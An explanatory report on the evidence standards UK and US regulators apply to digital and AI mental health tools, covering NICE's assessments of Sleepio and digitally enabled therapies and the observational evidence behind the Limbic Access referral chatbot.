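# Evidence standards regulators apply to AI mental health tools

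## Who judges a mental health tool and how improvement is measured

Digital mental health tools are apps, websites and other software for people with conditions such as depression, anxiety, insomnia or psychosis. Patients use some of them to answer questions before a first appointment, and others to learn the exercises of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a structured talking treatment that works on thoughts and habits). The newest allow open-ended conversations. Health authorities have to decide how much evidence a tool needs before patients use it.

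Few of the mental health tools assessed so far contain AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by November 2025, but none were for mental health, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use, had made recommendations on 30 digital mental health technologies by September 2025. In *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making*, Hopkin, Coole and colleagues (2026) counted two recommendations for routine use, 20 for use while companies collect more evidence, and 20 for research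 use only.

### Four separate decisions

A company that calls its app "approved" may be referring to any of four decisions, each made by a different body. The device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK or the FDA in the US, assesses whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it is safe and does what its maker claims. NICE judges whether the tool gives the NHS enough benefit for its money, compared with the care patients already get. NHS England checks whether the product meets the health service's digital standards, for example on data protection. A local NHS service, or an insurer in the US, decides whether to pay for it.

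The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* guidance, last revised in July 2026, classes software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more with data than store it, transmit it, show fixed content or perform a calculation that the user can easily check. A form that adds up a patient's depression score and shows the working can therefore fall outside the medical device rules. A chatbot that uses AI to gather and act on the same answers goes beyond those simple functions, and the MHRA counts triage as a medical purpose, so the rules will normally cover an AI referral chatbot.

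The device's class then depends on how much clinicians rely on its output. A company can certify a Class I device itself, while a Class IIa device needs approval from an independent body. If a chatbot estimates the probability that a patient has each of several conditions, and clinicians rely on that estimate to choose a treatment pathway, the MHRA calls the estimate "decisive information" and puts the tool in Class IIa. A manufacturer that disagrees must produce evidence before launch that clinicians do not use the output that way, and must keep checking after launch. Of the two AI referral chatbots in NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), Limbic Access is in Class IIa and the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant is in Class I.

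Under American law, too, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk software that meets the definition, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA's example is an app that offers a coping "skill of the day" to psychiatric patients when their anxiety rises. Of the remaining devices, those with the lowest risk must follow general rules, such as registering and reporting problems, but can generally go on sale without FDA review. For the others, the maker must provide a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before sale, by one of three routes. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires an independent demonstration of both. Under 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent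 to one already legally on sale. De Novo is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk, and the FDA can attach conditions specific to that kind.

Neither regulator considers cost in its decisions, but NICE does. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated in 2022) lists what NHS buyers may want to see from companies: evidence that the product works in a setting like the NHS, an estimate of its effect on the budget and, where the outlay is large, a cost-effectiveness analysis. NICE prefers to express health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Buyers do not have to use the framework, and NICE's faster early value assessment can allow use before the evidence is complete. The economic evidence is often limited. Hopkin and colleagues found that only 15 of the 78 studies behind NICE's digital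 mental health evaluations included a quality-of-life measure that can be used to calculate QALYs.

NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* is a framework that buyers use to check a product's clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether it can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. It does not cover clinical effectiveness. NHS England's *Other regulatory and assurance processes* states that DTAC is not an alternative to device regulation. *Event roundup DTAC reform*, from the trade association techUK, describes an event where officials corrected suppliers who treat DTAC as a "badge". NHS England (2026) has since cut the number of questions on the form by a quarter and told buyers to retire the old version by 6 April 2026.

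These approvals are cumulative. NICE's 2025 guidance lets NHS services use the two chatbots only once each has regulatory approval and has passed DTAC, and local services still don't have to buy either one. They may have less choice in future, because in February 2026 NICE launched a national programme under which the NHS will start to reimburse selected devices and digital tools consistently across the country, according to HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026).

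### Three kinds of tool

How much proof is reasonable depends on what the software does. Some tools collect information or sort referrals and leave treatment to clinicians. Others deliver treatment alongside a clinician, as when a patient works through an online CBT course and a therapist reads the answers and phones each week. A third kind treats patients without a clinician.

The argument for requiring more evidence from tools that work with less supervision is that their mistakes are less likely to be caught. If a chatbot records a symptom wrongly, the clinician can correct it at the assessment. If an online course does nothing for a patient, the supporting therapist can see the scores and offer something else, though the patient has lost some weeks. When software works alone, nobody is there to notice that a patient is getting worse. Any benefit must also come from the software itself,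 whereas in a supported course some of it may come from the therapist's weekly call.

NICE's framework mostly follows this logic. For software that records data for a clinician to look at later, NICE accepts real-world evaluations or studies of test accuracy. Software that uses a patient's symptoms to triage needs at least one high-quality study showing an improvement in a relevant outcome, but the study may be observational, and the outcome may be accuracy or time to diagnosis. For software that treats patients, NICE asks for an interventional study, in which researchers give people the tool and track the results. It prefers a randomised trial that compares the tool with a treatment the NHS already uses.

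The framework does not distinguish between treatment with a therapist and treatment without one, but in its 2025 briefing the FDA asked its advisers about the opportunities and challenges of devices with a "human in the loop" and of autonomous ones. Most of the digital mental health devices the FDA has authorised need a prescription. A company that wants to sell directly to the public must first show that people can use the product safely and effectively without a prescriber.

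Triage tools belong at the lowest level only if a clinician still sees everyone. If a tool wrongly turns someone away, that person never sees the clinician who would have caught the error. NICE's framework accounts for this by classifying triage systems according to whether they affect access to care. Systems that only manage staffing are in the lowest tier, while those that influence who gets seen are in the highest, along with software that provides treatment.

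### The questionnaires

Most of the evidence about these tools comes from a few short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. On the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 5 to 9 indicates mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) measures anxiety with seven questions scored the same way, for a maximum of 21.

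The third form, the Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS), measures how much the problem interferes with work, home, leisure, social life and family. Symptoms and disability often improve together, but the WSAS can detect when someone whose mood has lifted is still unable to go to work.

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, collects all three at every session. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018, revised 2024) explains why. Services used to measure patients only at the start and end of therapy, and many patients left without a final score. Those patients had tended to do less well, so the services overestimated their results. Now that services collect scores at every session, they nearly always have a last one to use, and the programme has outcome data on 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment.

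A high PHQ-9 score is a reason to look for depression, not a diagnosis. The GAD-7 has no questions about panic attacks, obsessions, intrusive memories or fear of social situations, so clinicians add more specific questionnaires for those conditions. Questions about suicide risk have greater limitations, which also apply to software that uses them to flag risk. Among people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, four in five were rated "low risk" at their most recent contact, and NHS England tells clinicians not to base decisions on standardised risk questions alone.

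### Recovery, improvement and the difference between them

NHS Talking Therapies uses these scores to report three results. Recovery means that a patient who started treatment as a clinical case, scoring at or above a set threshold, is no longer one at the end. Reliable improvement means that a patient's scores improved by more than measurement error can explain, and it applies to everyone who has a course of treatment, whether or not they started as a clinical case. Reliable recovery requires both.

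| Questionnaire | Range | Clinical case | Reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 0–27 | 10 or more | 6 points or more |
| GAD-7 | 0–21 | 8 or more | 4 points or more |

For a patient whose results rest on these two forms, the rules are:

- Recovery: PHQ-9 of at least 10 or GAD-7 of at least 8 at the start, and PHQ-9 below 10 and GAD-7 below 8 at the end.
- Reliable improvement: PHQ-9 down by at least 6 or GAD-7 down by at least 4, and neither score up by that much.
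- Reliable recovery: recovery and reliable improvement together.

For conditions such as social anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the questionnaire specific to that condition replaces the GAD-7 in the calculation. The WSAS is not part of the calculation.

A woman who starts treatment with a PHQ-9 of 11 and a GAD-7 of 8, and finishes with 9 and 7, counts towards the recovery rate because she began as a clinical case on both forms and ended as one on neither. But she does not count as reliably recovered. Her scores fell by only two points and one point, and a reliable change requires six points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7. A drop as small as hers could come from filling in the forms on a better day. A man whose PHQ-9 falls from 22 to 12 while his GAD-7 stays at 9 has not recovered, but he has improved reliably, and most people would say he has gained far more than she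 has.

A service's recovery rate leaves out patients who were never clinical cases:

recovery rate = 100 × patients who moved to recovery ÷ (patients who finished a course − those of them who started below the thresholds)

If 1,000 patients finish a course of at least two sessions and 80 of them started below the thresholds, those 80 are excluded from the recovery rate. If 460 of the remaining 920 recover, the rate is 50%. Patients with no final score count as not recovered. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Final July 2025* put the national rate at 50.1%. The national targets for 2028/29 use the stricter measures of reliable recovery (53% of patients) and reliable improvement (71%).

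Because recovery depends on a threshold, a service can raise its recovery rate by treating people who start just above it. NHS England lists a shift towards patients with less severe symptoms among the practices that improve the figures without helping anyone. A digital tool could have the same effect by accident if it makes self-referral easier for people with milder symptoms.

### What a study can show

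A symptom score can fall even if the tool did nothing. People tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better six weeks later whatever they did, an effect called regression to the mean. If app users' average GAD-7 anxiety score falls from 15 to 11, some of that drop, perhaps all of it, would have happened without the app, and a study with no comparison group can't show how much.

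A randomised controlled trial deals with this by choosing at random who gets the tool. If researchers randomly split 200 people with depression into two groups, the groups should be much alike in severity, motivation and everything else, so a later difference in their PHQ-9 scores probably comes from the app.

How much a difference between the groups means depends on what the comparison group received. A waitlist control group gets the app only after the trial ends. People waiting for an insomnia programme know they haven't started it, so the result mixes the programme's effect with the effect of hope and attention. An active control group gets another treatment, such as a printed self-help course for panic. A sham control group gets a look-alike app without the active ingredient, for instance one with the same games and reminders but no CBT exercises.

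When researchers cannot randomise, they may compare services before and after a change. Suppose recovery rises from 48% to 51% in services that adopt a referral chatbot, and from 48% to 49% over the same months in services that do not. The chatbot might have caused the extra two-percentage-point rise. The rise might also come from confounding, where another difference between the groups affects the result. For example, the adopting services may have hired more therapists that year, or the chatbot may have brought in milder cases.

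The FDA and NICE tend to favour different comparisons. The FDA says psychiatric trials typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except the therapeutic element, because the placebo response is high. Among the 78 studies in the evidence that reached NICE, Hopkin and colleagues found 42 randomised trials. Twenty-one studies compared the tool with standard care, 21 with an active control, 16 with a waitlist and one with a placebo, while 20 had no control group. Sixty met their main goal, but this success rate is hard to interpret because so many studies used a waitlist or had no control group. Fewer than half (34) reported on adverse events.

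Some of that gap is legitimate. A sham-controlled trial shows whether the active ingredient works, and a trial against standard care shows whether patients would be better off with the tool than with what they get now, which is what NICE needs to know. A waitlist-controlled trial answers neither question very well. The UK has had no agreed standard for the main trial of a digital mental health product, but the project page for MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* work with NICE announces a British standard for early 2027, with recommendations on controls, outcomes and length of follow-up.

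### Proxies, and the chain from information to recovery

Many tools reach patients on the basis of proxies, which are measures that a decision-maker accepts in place of a patient outcome. Examples include minutes saved per assessment, the number of people referred and a score on a computer test of attention. Unlike a shorter assessment, a fall in a patient's PHQ-9 score counts as an outcome because the questionnaire, though an imperfect measure of depression, records the patient's own symptoms.

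Proxies matter most for tools that collect information, because these tools don't provide treatment. NICE writes that referral chatbots "are not expected to directly affect service user outcomes". The case for them is that better information before the appointment should allow a better assessment, which should lead to the right treatment and so make recovery more likely.

There is good reason to think the middle of the chain holds. Each condition has its own recommended therapy, and what the clinician records as the main problem determines which one the patient is offered. Someone with PTSD and depression should be considered for trauma-focused therapy, but may never be considered for it if the clinician records "mixed anxiety and depression". Such errors are probably common, since fewer than a quarter of people with an anxiety disorder have ever had a professional recognise it.

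The other links are easier to doubt. Most people referred to NHS Talking Therapies have raised PHQ-9 or GAD-7 scores whatever their underlying condition, so a chatbot that collects only those scores does little to help a clinician choose between diagnoses. The clinician may not read the report, or might have asked the same questions anyway. A correct diagnosis of social anxiety may lead to a long wait for a specialised therapist. About half of patients do not recover even after a full course of treatment.

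Under NICE's framework, test accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical usefulness, and a company may need to link it to other studies that show what happens to patients after the test. This matters because only some of the patients whose treatment changes will recover as a result. If a chatbot moved five patients in every hundred from the wrong treatment to the right one, and the right treatment raised each one's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, both effects would be impressive, but the service's recovery rate would rise by only one point, from 50% to 51%. A randomised trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The median study in NICE's digital mental health evaluations analysed 129 people.

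## NICE on digital therapy for insomnia, depression and anxiety

NICE can recommend a digital treatment for routine use, or allow it for a limited time while the company collects more evidence. Its 2022 assessment of Sleepio, an online insomnia programme, shows how much evidence routine use required. A year later, NICE let NHS Talking Therapies use eight products for depression and anxiety based on weaker evidence, on condition that the companies collected the missing evidence.

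### Sleepio and the ordinary standard

Sleepio, made by Big Health, delivers CBT for insomnia (CBT-I). Users take a sleep test, keep a daily sleep diary and work through six weekly sessions on the thoughts and habits that keep them awake. The sessions use a virtual therapist and involve no human therapist. NICE's *Sleepio to treat insomnia and insomnia symptoms* (2022) recommended it for patients whose GP would otherwise offer sleeping pills or "sleep hygiene" (advice on habits such as caffeine use and bedtimes).

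Sleepio uses an AI algorithm to tailor the therapy to each user. NICE describes the algorithm in a single sentence and did not assess it separately. The trials tested the whole programme, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the tailoring.

The committee considered 28 studies. It counted 12 as randomised controlled trials, though six of those were secondary analyses of trial data. Researchers measured insomnia with symptom scales such as the Insomnia Severity Index. Four of the randomised trials took place in the UK, and in all four Sleepio reduced symptoms more than the comparison, which was standard care, a waiting list, a placebo or a control for attention. Many studies described standard care so vaguely that NICE's assessors could not tell whether it included sleeping pills, elements of CBT, or both.

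Dropout rates ranged from 11.2% to 61.6% across studies, although the studies defined dropout differently. Ten of the 12 trials accounted for dropouts with intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their original group whether or not they finish. Without it, a trial might compare only the people who liked Sleepio enough to complete it with the entire control group. Clinical experts suggested that some users leave because they are already sleeping better, but nobody had recorded the reasons, and the committee could not tell which way the dropouts had biased the results.

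Sleepio also had to save money. The cost model took no account of how well anyone slept: it assumed that Sleepio works as well as the alternatives and counted only the effect on spending. The spending data came from nine GP practices in Buckinghamshire, where researchers compared the use of primary care before and after Sleepio arrived. The model put the first-year saving, mostly from fewer GP appointments and sleeping pills, at £49.52 per user. At a price of £45, that left:

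£49.52 − £45.00 = £4.52 saved per user in the first year

Big Health had lowered its price to £45 in stages. It first proposed a charge based on the size of the local population, which came to £90 per user if 1% of people took up the programme. The assessors expected 0.58%, which raised the cost to £155.17 per user. Its second offer came to £66.11 per user, which would have cost the NHS £16.59 more than it saved in the first year. Over three years it would have saved £68.97, but the committee did not think the evidence supported a forecast that long. In its draft guidance, NICE had written only that Sleepio "shows promise" and that the saving was uncertain, and it changed its position because of the price cut rather than any new trial.

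A small error in the estimate could erase the £4.52 saving. The analysis attributed every change in the practices' use of care to Sleepio. The assessors could not link NHS records to Sleepio accounts, so NICE did not know which patients had used the programme or whether those who improved were the ones who saw their GP less. The committee still judged Sleepio "at least cost neutral and very likely cost saving" at the new price.

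The committee was stricter about replacing face-to-face CBT-I with Sleepio, although the possible saving was much larger. Face-to-face CBT-I costs about £542 per patient, nearly £500 more than Sleepio, but no study had compared the two directly on clinical outcomes. One pooled analysis found digital CBT-I no worse than face-to-face therapy, while another found face-to-face therapy superior, and few of the studies in either analysis had tested Sleepio. The committee concluded that GPs should not refer patients to Sleepio if they can get face-to-face CBT-I, and it asked for a study of these patients. It also wanted pregnant women and people with other illnesses to have a medical assessment before using Sleepio, because another disorder, such as sleep apnoea, may be causing their poor sleep.

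Even a full recommendation did not oblige the NHS to pay. An NHS England spokesperson said the funding requirement covered only medicines that had passed a technology appraisal, according to Digital Health News' *Insomnia app unavailable for most of NHS despite NICE approval*.

NICE has since changed its test for routine use. A paper for NICE's board describes removing the "cost-saving remit", and the current rules are based on clinical and cost effectiveness. A product that costs more than existing care can now pass if the health gain is worth the price.

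### Early value assessment, step by step

Early value assessment lets patients use a promising product before NICE has the kind of evidence it had for Sleepio. The company has to supply the missing evidence later, as with Germany's conditional listing of health apps. According to Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) at the University of Exeter, NICE launched the process in 2022 and tested it in a series of pilots.

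In its HealthTech programme manual, NICE (2025) made the process permanent, renamed it "early-use" guidance and merged three older assessment programmes into one. NICE also moved older guidance into a single numbering series. The Sleepio guidance changed from MTG70 to HTG624 in December 2025 with its content unchanged, and the depression assessment changed from HTE8 to HTG675.

NICE first chooses a topic by looking for a national need that the NHS is not meeting and for products that might help. For early-use guidance, these products should already have regulatory approval but be little used in the NHS or early in their development. NICE then spends about ten weeks on the scope, which defines the patients, the products and the existing care to compare them with. It decides between early-use and routine guidance only at the end of scoping, according to its *Processes for developing guidance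 in the HealthTech programme*. A company cannot have its product removed simply by asking.

NICE then writes the evidence review or appoints an external assessment group, a team of independent researchers, to write it. The group looks for published and unpublished studies, describes the main biases and, if possible, builds a simple economic model. It does not have to appraise every study in full. Companies with a product in the review have ten working days to point out factual errors.

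NICE sets no minimum number or type of trial. Under its *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, reviewers should consider surrogate and intermediate outcomes where data on final outcomes are limited. They can use studies of other patients or settings if no study fits the question. The committee then considers whether the product has "plausible potential" to meet the need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early. The committee should require more confidence in the product's value where the NHS could not recover its money if it changed its mind.

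The committee can allow use with ordinary NHS funding while the company generates evidence, restrict the product to research, or advise against it. Companies and other interested parties have 15 working days to comment on the draft.

For each group of products it allows, NICE publishes an evidence generation plan. The plan sets out the uncertainties the next committee will need to resolve, normally within three years of the guidance, and suggests how to study them. Companies must arrange the funding and the research. NICE checks after six months that they have started, can ask for a progress summary at 12 months, and expects a report every year after that. NHS services are supposed to use the product during this period only if the company is generating the evidence.

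NICE can withdraw a recommendation at any stage, for example if there is a serious safety concern, the company has stopped engaging, the study will not answer the essential questions, or the product is no longer available. Products that complete the process return to a committee for a decision on routine use.

### Nine recommendations on uneven evidence

The depression and anxiety assessments were the sixth and seventh to use the new process, according to NICE's *Eight digitally enabled therapies to treat depression and anxiety in adults* (2023). They covered "digitally enabled therapies", in which software delivers a substantial part of the treatment and a practitioner or therapist in NHS Talking Therapies supports the patient.

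For depression, NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023) covers six products. The committee recommended three online CBT courses for use while more evidence was collected: Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression. The evidence came from 32 studies, including 14 randomised trials. Most of the studies with a comparison group used a waiting list or usual care, whereas NICE wanted to know how the products compared with the treatments NHS Talking Therapies already provides. In 18 studies, some participants had anxiety or another mood disorder instead of, or as well as, depression. The committee still considered the evidence enough to show promise. It recommended three other products only for research: Wysa, which had limited evidence, and Iona Mind and Minddistrict, which had no relevant evidence.

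The evidence for anxiety was weaker. NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with anxiety disorders* covers 11 products, of which only six had relevant published evidence. Of the 19 studies, four were randomised trials and 12 followed users without a comparison group. NICE recommended the six products, each for a specific condition, and limited the other five (Cerina, Iona Mind, Minddistrict, Resony and Wysa) to research.

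SilverCloud, which makes Space from Anxiety, also offered programmes for obsessive compulsive disorder, panic, phobias, health anxiety and social anxiety. NICE limited those programmes to research after the external assessment group advised against applying evidence from one product or condition to another.

The group also pointed out that a waiting list did not count as standard care. NICE reported that researchers had compared only two of the anxiety products with standard care, and that both had results comparable to the standard treatments. These were Spring, a guided self-help course for PTSD, and iCT-SAD, an online form of cognitive therapy for social anxiety. But NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digitally enabled therapies for adults with anxiety disorders* (2023) records comparative evidence only for Spring, and "no evidence" for iCT-SAD. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digitally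 enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023) rates the comparative evidence as limited for two products and absent for the third.

| Product | Condition | Evidence against NHS standard care (December 2023) | Recommendation since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the Blues | Depression | Limited | Removed |
| Deprexis | Depression | Limited | Removed |
| Space from Depression | Depression | None | Still in place |
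| Beating the Blues | Generalised anxiety | None | Removed |
| Space from Anxiety | Generalised anxiety | None | Still in place |
| Perspectives | Body dysmorphic disorder | None | Still in place |
| iCT-PTSD | PTSD | None | Still in place |
| Spring | PTSD | Available | Still in place |
| iCT-SAD | Social anxiety | None | Still in place |

NICE describes two of the products it assessed, Wysa and Iona Mind, as using AI. Wysa is an app with a chatbot, and Iona Mind uses machine learning to adapt its programme to the user. NICE recommended neither for early use in depression or anxiety because there was not enough evidence. It did not recommend Minddistrict, which it does not describe as using AI, for the same reason. In July 2025 NICE used the same early route for software that gathers information from patients before their NHS Talking Therapies assessment.

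The economic case depended heavily on therapists' time. Digital therapy for anxiety takes about four hours of a clinician's time, compared with ten for standard care, according to Pharmafile's *NICE recommends nine digital treatment options for depression and anxiety*. The committee recognised the risk of relying on hours saved as a proxy for cost-effectiveness, because a therapy that is cheaper but less effective may cost more in the long run.

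The depression model suggested that the three products could be cost-effective for less severe depression but were less likely than other standard treatments to be the best value. It left out the cost of training and setup. The assessors used unpublished data from two NHS services to estimate that Minddistrict could be cost-effective for social anxiety, but the committee still restricted it to research.

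### Why a clinician's assessment came first

NICE allowed NHS Talking Therapies to offer these products only after a clinician had assessed the patient, partly because each product is designed for a specific condition. Spring, for example, is for PTSD after a single traumatic event, so a patient whose main problem is obsessive compulsive disorder needs a different treatment.

The other reason is risk. Clinical experts told the committee that people who have suicidal thoughts or trouble concentrating would do better with more contact with a therapist. After the assessment, a practitioner or therapist checks in by phone or message every week or two and reviews progress. If a patient's scores get worse or they stop using the programme, the clinician can get in touch and offer more intensive treatment.

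NICE in effect accepted these precautions in place of safety data. Few of the studies had reported on adverse events, so the absence of reported harm was weak evidence of safety. Clinical experts said they did not expect more adverse events than with standard care, provided that services followed their usual procedures. This approach is reasonable for a CBT course in which a therapist regularly checks the patient's scores, but not for software that treats people without supervision.

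NICE had applied a different standard to Sleepio. Patients can refer themselves, and NICE asked for a medical assessment only for people at higher risk of another sleep disorder. But Sleepio had been tested in randomised trials, the assessors had found no serious adverse events related to its use, and more than 100,000 people in the UK had used it.

### What the companies had to show

The evidence plans are considerably more demanding than the assessments that let the products in. NICE wrote that its committee "will not be able to make a positive recommendation" unless companies fill four gaps. They must:

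- compare the product with non-digital treatment in NHS Talking Therapies;
- report the outcomes that the service uses, along with relapse;
- record harms and how many patients needed more intensive treatment;
- measure the staff time and other resources involved.

NICE requires rates of recovery, reliable recovery, reliable improvement and reliable deterioration (scores worsening by more than measurement error). The service already routinely collects most of the data companies need to calculate these. Relapse is harder to measure because services do not routinely record it. NICE also wants data on quality of life, patients' experience and the reasons people stop treatment, as supporting evidence. Ideally, it would like symptoms, daily functioning and quality of life to be followed for up to a year.

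Some patients try a digital course and then move on to a therapist. If one of them recovers, the service records a recovery even though the app may have contributed nothing. NICE therefore asks for scores at the start and end of the digital treatment as well as for the whole episode of care.

NICE suggests a parallel cohort study, which follows patients who use the product and similar patients who receive non-digital care. This design fits easily into a working service, but the results may be confounded because people who choose an app may differ from those who prefer a therapist. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded, so NICE asks for data on severity, employment, previous treatment and willingness to use digital therapy.

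NICE prefers randomised trials for comparing treatments, if researchers can do them well, but accepts that a good cohort study could be enough. NHS England is stricter. Its separate assessment of digitally enabled therapies, which products must pass before services can use them, requires a randomised trial showing that the therapy works. A company without such a trial could satisfy both bodies by randomly assigning willing patients to the digital product or to ordinary care.

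NICE does not fund this work. When the plans came out in December 2023, companies could expect to compete for support through the government's Office for Life Sciences, but the scheme's business case had not yet been approved.

### As the evidence period ends

NICE has removed three of the nine recommendations, none because of a trial result. It removed Beating the Blues from the depression guidance in February 2024, after its maker, 365 Health Solutions, stopped trading, and the product is no longer in the anxiety guidance either. In January 2025 it removed Deprexis, which was no longer available in the UK. NICE's recommendations still include five products for anxiety and one for depression, Space from Depression.

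Space from Depression was also the depression product with the largest gaps in its evidence. When NICE published its plan, there was no evidence comparing the product with NHS standard care, although a comparison was under way, and none on adverse responses to treatment or quality of life. Beating the Blues and Deprexis had at least limited evidence on all three.

The plans give companies three years but no start date. The period ended on 16 May 2026 if it began when the depression guidance was published, or ends on 14 December 2026 if it began when the plans were published. NICE also said it would review both sets of guidance within four years, which for depression means by May 2027. Companies that are running late can arrange an extension, though NICE may withdraw the guidance if data collection falls behind.

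NICE's page for the depression guidance shows no sign of a review. Its last update is dated January 2025, the month Deprexis came off the list. The manual's monitoring rules do not require NICE to publish companies' progress reports, so data collection could be on schedule or badly behind without any change to the page.

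## AI referral chatbots in NHS Talking Therapies: how they spread and what was measured

When NICE published its guidance on AI referral chatbots in July 2025, about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services were already using one, Limbic Access. Local services had bought it from its maker, the London company Limbic, without waiting for a national recommendation. Most of the evidence came from Limbic's staff, who reported shorter assessments, more referrals from minority groups and a recovery rate twice as high among patients who used the chatbot.

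### From the first question to the clinician's report

Limbic Access opens as a chat window when someone visits a service's website. It asks for the visitor's age, and for their location because each service covers a particular area, then directs anyone ineligible to other help. This eligibility check does not depend on symptoms, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot then collects contact details and demographic information.

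At that point the person has given enough information for a referral and can stop, but about 97% agree to continue. They describe the problem in their own words, fill in the PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WSAS (21 questions in total), and answer some extra screening questions. Services have usually asked these questions at the first assessment instead.

The answers, including the one to the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts, also help staff judge risk. At Everyturn Mental Health, a provider with nine Talking Therapies services, staff used the scores and any risk factors to decide how long each patient's assessment should be. Patients who had answered every question could book their own assessment time. In any Talking Therapies service, a healthcare professional is supposed to contact anyone whose referral raises concerns about their safety.

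Limbic Access adds the information it collects to the patient's electronic record before the assessment. The clinician gets a report with the patient's concerns, risk level, questionnaire scores and what NICE calls "diagnosis predictors".

The chatbot uses a machine-learning model to predict the patient's two most likely problems from their answers, according to *Limbic*, the Health Research Authority's public summary of a planned trial. It then offers up to two more questionnaires. Someone whose answers point to social anxiety, for example, might get a questionnaire about fear of social situations. The software can also suggest a "problem descriptor", the service's term for the condition a clinician records. Under NHS England's manual, services should not assign a descriptor until a clinician has done a full assessment, and NICE excluded the software's descriptor suggestions from its evaluation.

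An ordinary web form could check eligibility, add up a PHQ-9 score and offer a booking calendar without AI. Limbic uses AI to personalise the chatbot's replies and questions and to predict the patient's problems. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that helps new products spread through the health service, also describes the use of deep learning to sort patients by risk.

The prediction model came after the tool was already widely used. In 2022 the Health Research Authority described it as an extension to the existing system. The main recovery study, by Rollwage and colleagues, covered patients who went through services between November 2021 and August 2022. They acknowledge that the version they studied collected fairly generic information, mainly about depression, generalised anxiety and daily functioning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the suggested diagnoses.

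### How the chatbot spread

In a small early pilot, Vita Health Group, which runs NHS services, tried Limbic Access in four of them for a month and then adopted it permanently, HTN reported. Limbic estimated that the tool had saved 20 minutes per referral and 86 hours of clinical time in total, which implies about 260 referrals. Rollwage and colleagues also mention a pilot of 7,176 patients with one provider before the wider commercial launch.

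By mid-2022, more than 15% of services were using the chatbot. A single provider often runs several services, so one contract could cover more than one. Four providers ran the 18 services that Limbic's researchers analysed that year. Between September 2021 and March 2023, 157,416 people referred themselves through the chatbot. Limbic now says it reaches 45% of NHS Talking Therapies and more than 500,000 patients.

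Providers had practical reasons to buy Limbic's chatbot. Living Well Consortium, the largest Talking Therapies provider in Birmingham and Solihull, introduced it in October 2023, when it was receiving 11,000 referrals a year, 400% more than in 2019. The provider wanted to take on more patients without overwhelming its clinicians, according to a sponsored article in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers. The price also made it easy to start, because Limbic charges no fixed fee. NICE listed a cost of £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, depending on volume, so a service with 5,000 chatbot referrals a year would pay between £21,000 and about £33,000.

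None of the national requirements obliged Limbic to prove that the chatbot helps more patients recover.

| Requirement | What it covers | Proof of better recovery needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Device certification (Class IIa) | Safety, and whether the device does what its maker claims | Only if the maker claims it |
| DTAC | Clinical safety, data protection, security, interoperability and usability | No |
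| Digital clinical safety assurance | Whether health software is safe and meets national standards | No |
| MHRA guidance on digital mental health technology | Whether software is a device, and in which class | No |

The MHRA guidance explains how the device rules apply and is not a separate approval. One clinical expert told NICE that the companies are responsible for digital clinical safety.

Limbic announced its chatbot's Class IIa certification in January 2023. Bdaily's *Health tech startup achieves world-first certification for AI mental health chatbot* (2023) reported that SGS, the auditing company that certified the chatbot, had reviewed evidence from more than 60,000 referrals, including a "53 per cent improvement in recovery rates". This and most of the other results in the announcement match those that Rollwage and colleagues published 11 months later, in a study that did not randomise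 patients.

### The doubled recovery rate

Rollwage and colleagues followed 64,862 patients in Everyturn's nine services. Of these, 21,568 had referred themselves through the chatbot. The other 43,294 had come by phone or web form, or through a GP or another health service. All the results favoured the chatbot group.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
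| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Reliable recovery | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The recovery figures cover about 20,300 patients who had finished treatment. A gap of 30.6 percentage points would be remarkable for a new therapy, let alone for software that collects information before therapy starts. The announcement's "53 per cent" appears to be this gap divided by the chatbot group's recovery rate (30.6 ÷ 58). Dividing by the lower rate, as is usual, would give an improvement of 112%.

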